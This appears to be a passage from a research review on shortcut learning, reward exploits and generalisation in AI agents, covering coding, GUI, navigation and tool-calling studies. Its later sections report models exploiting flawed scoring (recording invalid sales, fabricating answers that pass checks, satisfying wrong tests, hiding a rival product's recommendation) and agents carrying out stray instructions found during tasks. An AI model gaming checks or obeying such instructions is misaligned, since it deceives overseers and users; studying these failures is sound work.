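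Researchers who control the environment can also vary the training. *How Complete Must an Environment Be to Train a Capable GUI Agent?* (2026) concerns agents that operate software through its windows and buttons. One agent trained in a full copy of the environment and another in a pruned copy, and each then attempted 183 tasks in both. The agent trained in the full copy succeeded 101 times there and 104 times in the pruned copy. The agent trained in the pruned copy succeeded 98 times there and 102 times in the full copy. Both did slightly better in the copy they had not trained in, but the differences are small enough to be chance. Neither agent seems to have depended on anything specific to its own copy, although both could have depended on features that the two copies shared.

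Transcripts make such tests more informative because they show how an agent copes with a change, which a pass rate does not. One model took 37 steps to fix a bug in the web framework Django. After Chen and colleagues rewrote the repository, it took 217 steps to submit the same fix. In the two models for which they report figures, more than 80% of the extra steps went into finding the relevant code.

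### Cues that appear along the way

A classifier's cue is in the input from the start, but an agent's cue may appear only after certain steps, because the agent's actions partly determine what it sees next. For example, an agent might learn to stop searching whenever a search returns exactly one file. Changing the opening instructions would not affect this habit. Changing an early search result might, but it could also change the agent's later steps, and the investigator could no longer attribute later differences to the cue. One remedy is to save the run just before the cue appears, restart it from there with and without the cue, and compare the next action, although someone still has to choose the restart point.

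An agent's own previous action can be a cue too. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, studied agents that follow written directions through photographs of real homes. They trained one agent without the pictures or the directions, so its only inputs were its last action and which moves were possible. In unfamiliar houses it reached the goal 17.1% of the time, compared with 16.3% for a rule that picks a random direction and walks forward. The small gain came from regularities in the training routes, which rarely turned left immediately after turning right.

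According to *No More, No Less* (2026), agents working at a command line sometimes complete their task but also carry out unrelated instructions they find along the way. Benchmarks that check only the outcome don't detect these extra actions.

The person who builds an environment often writes its tests too. If they assume that the configuration file comes first in its folder, they are unlikely to vary its position in either the tasks or the tests. It is also hard to get independent tests from language models. When Rajan had one write extra tests to block wrong fixes, 61.9% of its tests also rejected the correct fix. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a repair process that included "blind re-implementation", which presumably means solving the task without seeing the reference solution. This is a sensible way to expose a designer's assumptions, but Rajan's later attack on the repaired benchmark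 shows that it missed some flaws.

Altering an environment can also make it look artificial. In the rewritten repositories, a class called "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite", and a model that can recognise tests might notice.

### Hiding the task description

For coding agents, the closest counterpart to a hypothesis-only model would be a new agent trained with the task descriptions removed from every environment. Developers would then count how often it passed the hidden tests. A high pass rate would mean that the repository alone reveals the task, for example because the bug is always in the most recently edited file. Nobody seems to have published this test for coding agents.

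Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) hid the repository instead. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, they gave models only a bug report and the repository's name and asked which file needed changing. The best model was right for 76% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, whose repositories have 764 Python files on average. For seven popular repositories outside the benchmark, the best result was 53%. The gap suggests that the models had memorised parts of the benchmark. The 53% is harder to interpret, because a model may legitimately know how a famous library is organised, and some bug reports mention the file. The researchers also prompted the models without training them, so they could have missed regularities that models would learn in training.

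An even simpler baseline takes no action. τ-bench tests customer-service agents mainly by checking the final state of a database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. In many airline tasks the agent should refuse the request, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that learned to refuse everything would therefore look fairly competent on the airline tasks.

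Navigation agents have been tested with partial inputs the longest, with mixed results. In Thomason and colleagues' study, an agent that had the directions but no pictures reached the goal in 22.1% of unfamiliar houses, compared with 19.6% for the full agent. Both had trained only on correct routes. When agents instead followed their own choices in training and learned from their mistakes, the full agent reached the goal in 21.8% and the one without pictures in 13.9%. The apparent shortcut depended on the training method as well as the data. In a later environment where agents could move freely, *Beyond the Nav-Graph* (2020) found that removing the instructions or any of the visual input made the agent worse.

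### Testing in someone else's environment

In the strictest external test, a second team would rebuild the same tasks from written descriptions, without seeing the first team's environments. A change of task could not then explain a drop in the agent's score. This test, too, seems to have been proposed but not run. Existing studies change the tasks, the scaffold or both.

The best result so far comes from Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They trained a large open model, Kimi K2.7 Code, by reinforcement learning on 1,700 programming tasks, and it improved on all six outside benchmarks they tested. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which uses a scaffold absent from training, its score rose from 67.4% to 82.0%. On SWE-Marathon, where agents build complete systems over several hours in another unfamiliar scaffold, it completed 5 of 20 tasks,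 up from 1. The 67.4% baseline came from an outside tester, and a similar published baseline differed from the researchers' own measurement by 4.5 points, but that is much less than the 14.6-point gain.

Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, whose tasks they used, so they had an interest in a good result. Still, they chose the final version of the model in advance, and the improvement was also significant on benchmarks that came out after the company collected its tasks. A model that had learned only the quirks of 1,700 environments would not have improved this much elsewhere. Their model could still have learned some quirks, because a higher score on outside benchmarks doesn't measure how much of the improvement on the training tasks failed to carry over.

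Other results differ on whether training carries over between working with and without an agent scaffold. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on code repair without a scaffold also improved results with one. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested SWE-agent-LM-32B, the coding agent whose training records Rajan examined. Without its usual scaffold, the agent was no better at writing missing methods in Django than the model its developers had started from. The two results don't conflict, because this agent had learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

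A lower score in a new scaffold does not prove that an agent learned a shortcut either. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat the scaffold as part of the environment. Before they trained it, the same model fixed 57.2%, 62.4% or 64.0% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, depending on which of three scaffolds it used. An external test of a trained agent therefore needs the untrained model's scores in both the training scaffold and the new one.

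### Grouping failed runs

Slice discovery has been easier to adapt, and researchers have already tried it on agents. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment banking work, a language model marks and describes the earliest clear mistake in each failed run. People help group the descriptions into recurring types, and the language model then assigns each failure to one of them. *ProbeAgent* (2026) builds new tasks with working checks to look for failures that the original benchmark doesn't contain, then groups the failures by cause and describes each group.

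Both methods start from failures, so they miss any shortcut that always works in the available tasks, as the older versions do. New tasks help only if they break the regularity that the agent relies on. No published study has tested either method on agents with planted shortcuts.

Groups of runs can also mislead. *Failure as a Process* (2026) describes an earlier study of 9,374 agent runs in which longer runs failed more often overall, but the relationship reversed once the researchers accounted for task difficulty. Someone who grouped the failures without accounting for difficulty might have concluded that long runs cause failure. The paper also mentions "Lucky Passes", runs that succeed through fragile trial and error, which a search limited to failures would miss.

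### Varying the environment during training

Developers can also try to prevent shortcuts without finding out which ones an agent has. They randomise features of the environment, so that a feature $c$ no longer predicts the right action $a$:

$$P(a \mid c) = P(a).$$

An agent then gains nothing by following $c$. For example, if developers shuffle the order of the tools in every task, a tool's position can't become a useful cue. They can do this without knowing whether the agent would have used position, but they still have to think of shuffling it.

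Zhou and colleagues measured how far this protection extends to features that training did not vary. They trained a small model to call tools, using three kinds of change: altered wording, extra tools, and misleading names or descriptions of cost and speed. They then tested it on cases with misleading names and descriptions:

| Training | Accuracy on misleading names and descriptions |
|---|---|
| Unaltered examples | 18.8% |
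| Altered wording and extra tools | 23.0% |
| All three kinds of change | 30.3% |

Varying other features brought a little over a third of the benefit of varying the right one. The fully varied training also raised accuracy from 32% to 41% on errors that appear while a tool is running, such as timeouts, although no training example contained them. This was partly because the model gave up less often after an error. Accuracy on unaltered tests stayed about the same. All these results come from a 3-billion-parameter model and mostly single tool calls, and nobody knows whether the indirect benefits would be larger or smaller for a frontier agent.

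The number of environments is a poor guide to how well they protect against shortcuts. If one program generates 1,000 environments, any feature it never changes is the same in all of them, as the coin's position was in CoinRun. Environments from several independent builders should help more than additional ones from a single builder, because each builder makes different assumptions. But the builders can still share conventions, such as where programmers usually keep configuration files.

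Randomising everything would be a mistake, because some regularities are useful. For example, clear tool names help an agent in real work, and training it with meaningless names could teach it to ignore tool names.

### Reward exploits after reinforcement learning

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings to measure how often models exploit flawed instructions or scoring. In one, a salesperson's assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, the file describing the task is empty, but a made-up answer in the right format passes the check. In a third, a programming problem comes with a test that expects a wrong result.

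They compared four pairs of open models, each before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The exploit rate rose in every pair, by 32% to 170% of its earlier level. The pair with the smallest rise is a weak comparison, because the earlier model had already learned from reasoning written by other models trained this way. Averaged over the models, the exploit rate rose in all but one setting. The relative increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. The training data included mathematics and code, so exploits that were rewarded in training may have carried over.

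Part of the rise may reflect greater ability, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had no access to the training environments of the leading models they tested, and they say they can't tell how much exploitation comes from specific tricks that training rewarded and how much from a general style of reasoning. More reasoning at the time of use had only a weak effect on exploitation. Telling models not to use the exploit reduced exploitation in most of them, but the researchers point out that developers can give such a specific instruction only if they know the exploit.

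None of these rates measures reliance on cues. An agent that searches for the answer file and copies it exploits every task without depending on a particular name or position. If an agent works honestly but finds the right file only when it comes first, it relies on a shortcut even though its exploit rate is zero. Training could make exploits more common while reducing reliance on cues, for example by making agents better at searching.

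Two of the settings use paired comparisons. In one, the researchers measured whether an email assistant hides a message recommending a rival email assistant more often than a message recommending a workplace chat assistant. This is a targeted ablation, but it changes a feature that gives the model a reason to cheat, not an irrelevant regularity learned in training.

### The case for transfer and the case against it

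The best argument that the older lessons apply to agents is that those lessons don't depend on the kind of system being trained. If two rules earn the same reward in every training environment, the reward can't favour the intended one, whether the learner is a small image classifier or a large language model. There is also direct evidence, since agents have come to depend both on planted cues and on action names that nobody had planted. As in the older cases, developers noticed calculator hacking before they wrote a test for it.

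The best argument against applying this record to agents is that they start with much broader knowledge and abilities. A classifier trained on X-rays from two hospitals has learned from almost nothing else, whereas an agent is built on a model trained on an enormous amount of text and can read a tool's description, notice an error and try again. General-purpose models still performed well when synonyms replaced the action names in a shopping task. Reinforcement learning left the gap between ordinary and altered tests about the same in two small models, and it improved Kimi's results on six outside benchmarks. Many of the worst collapses in performance, including those that Gu and colleagues found, involved agents trained by imitation.

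This second argument is a strong reason not to borrow numbers from other fields. A COVID-19 model lost half its advantage over chance at a new site, but we can't use that result to predict how much a coding agent will lose in a new scaffold. The argument is much weaker against the reasoning behind the tests, because an agent that recovers when a tool is renamed may still depend on something that nobody renamed. People outside the companies that train leading agents don't know how often this happens, because they can't rebuild or vary environments they have never seen.
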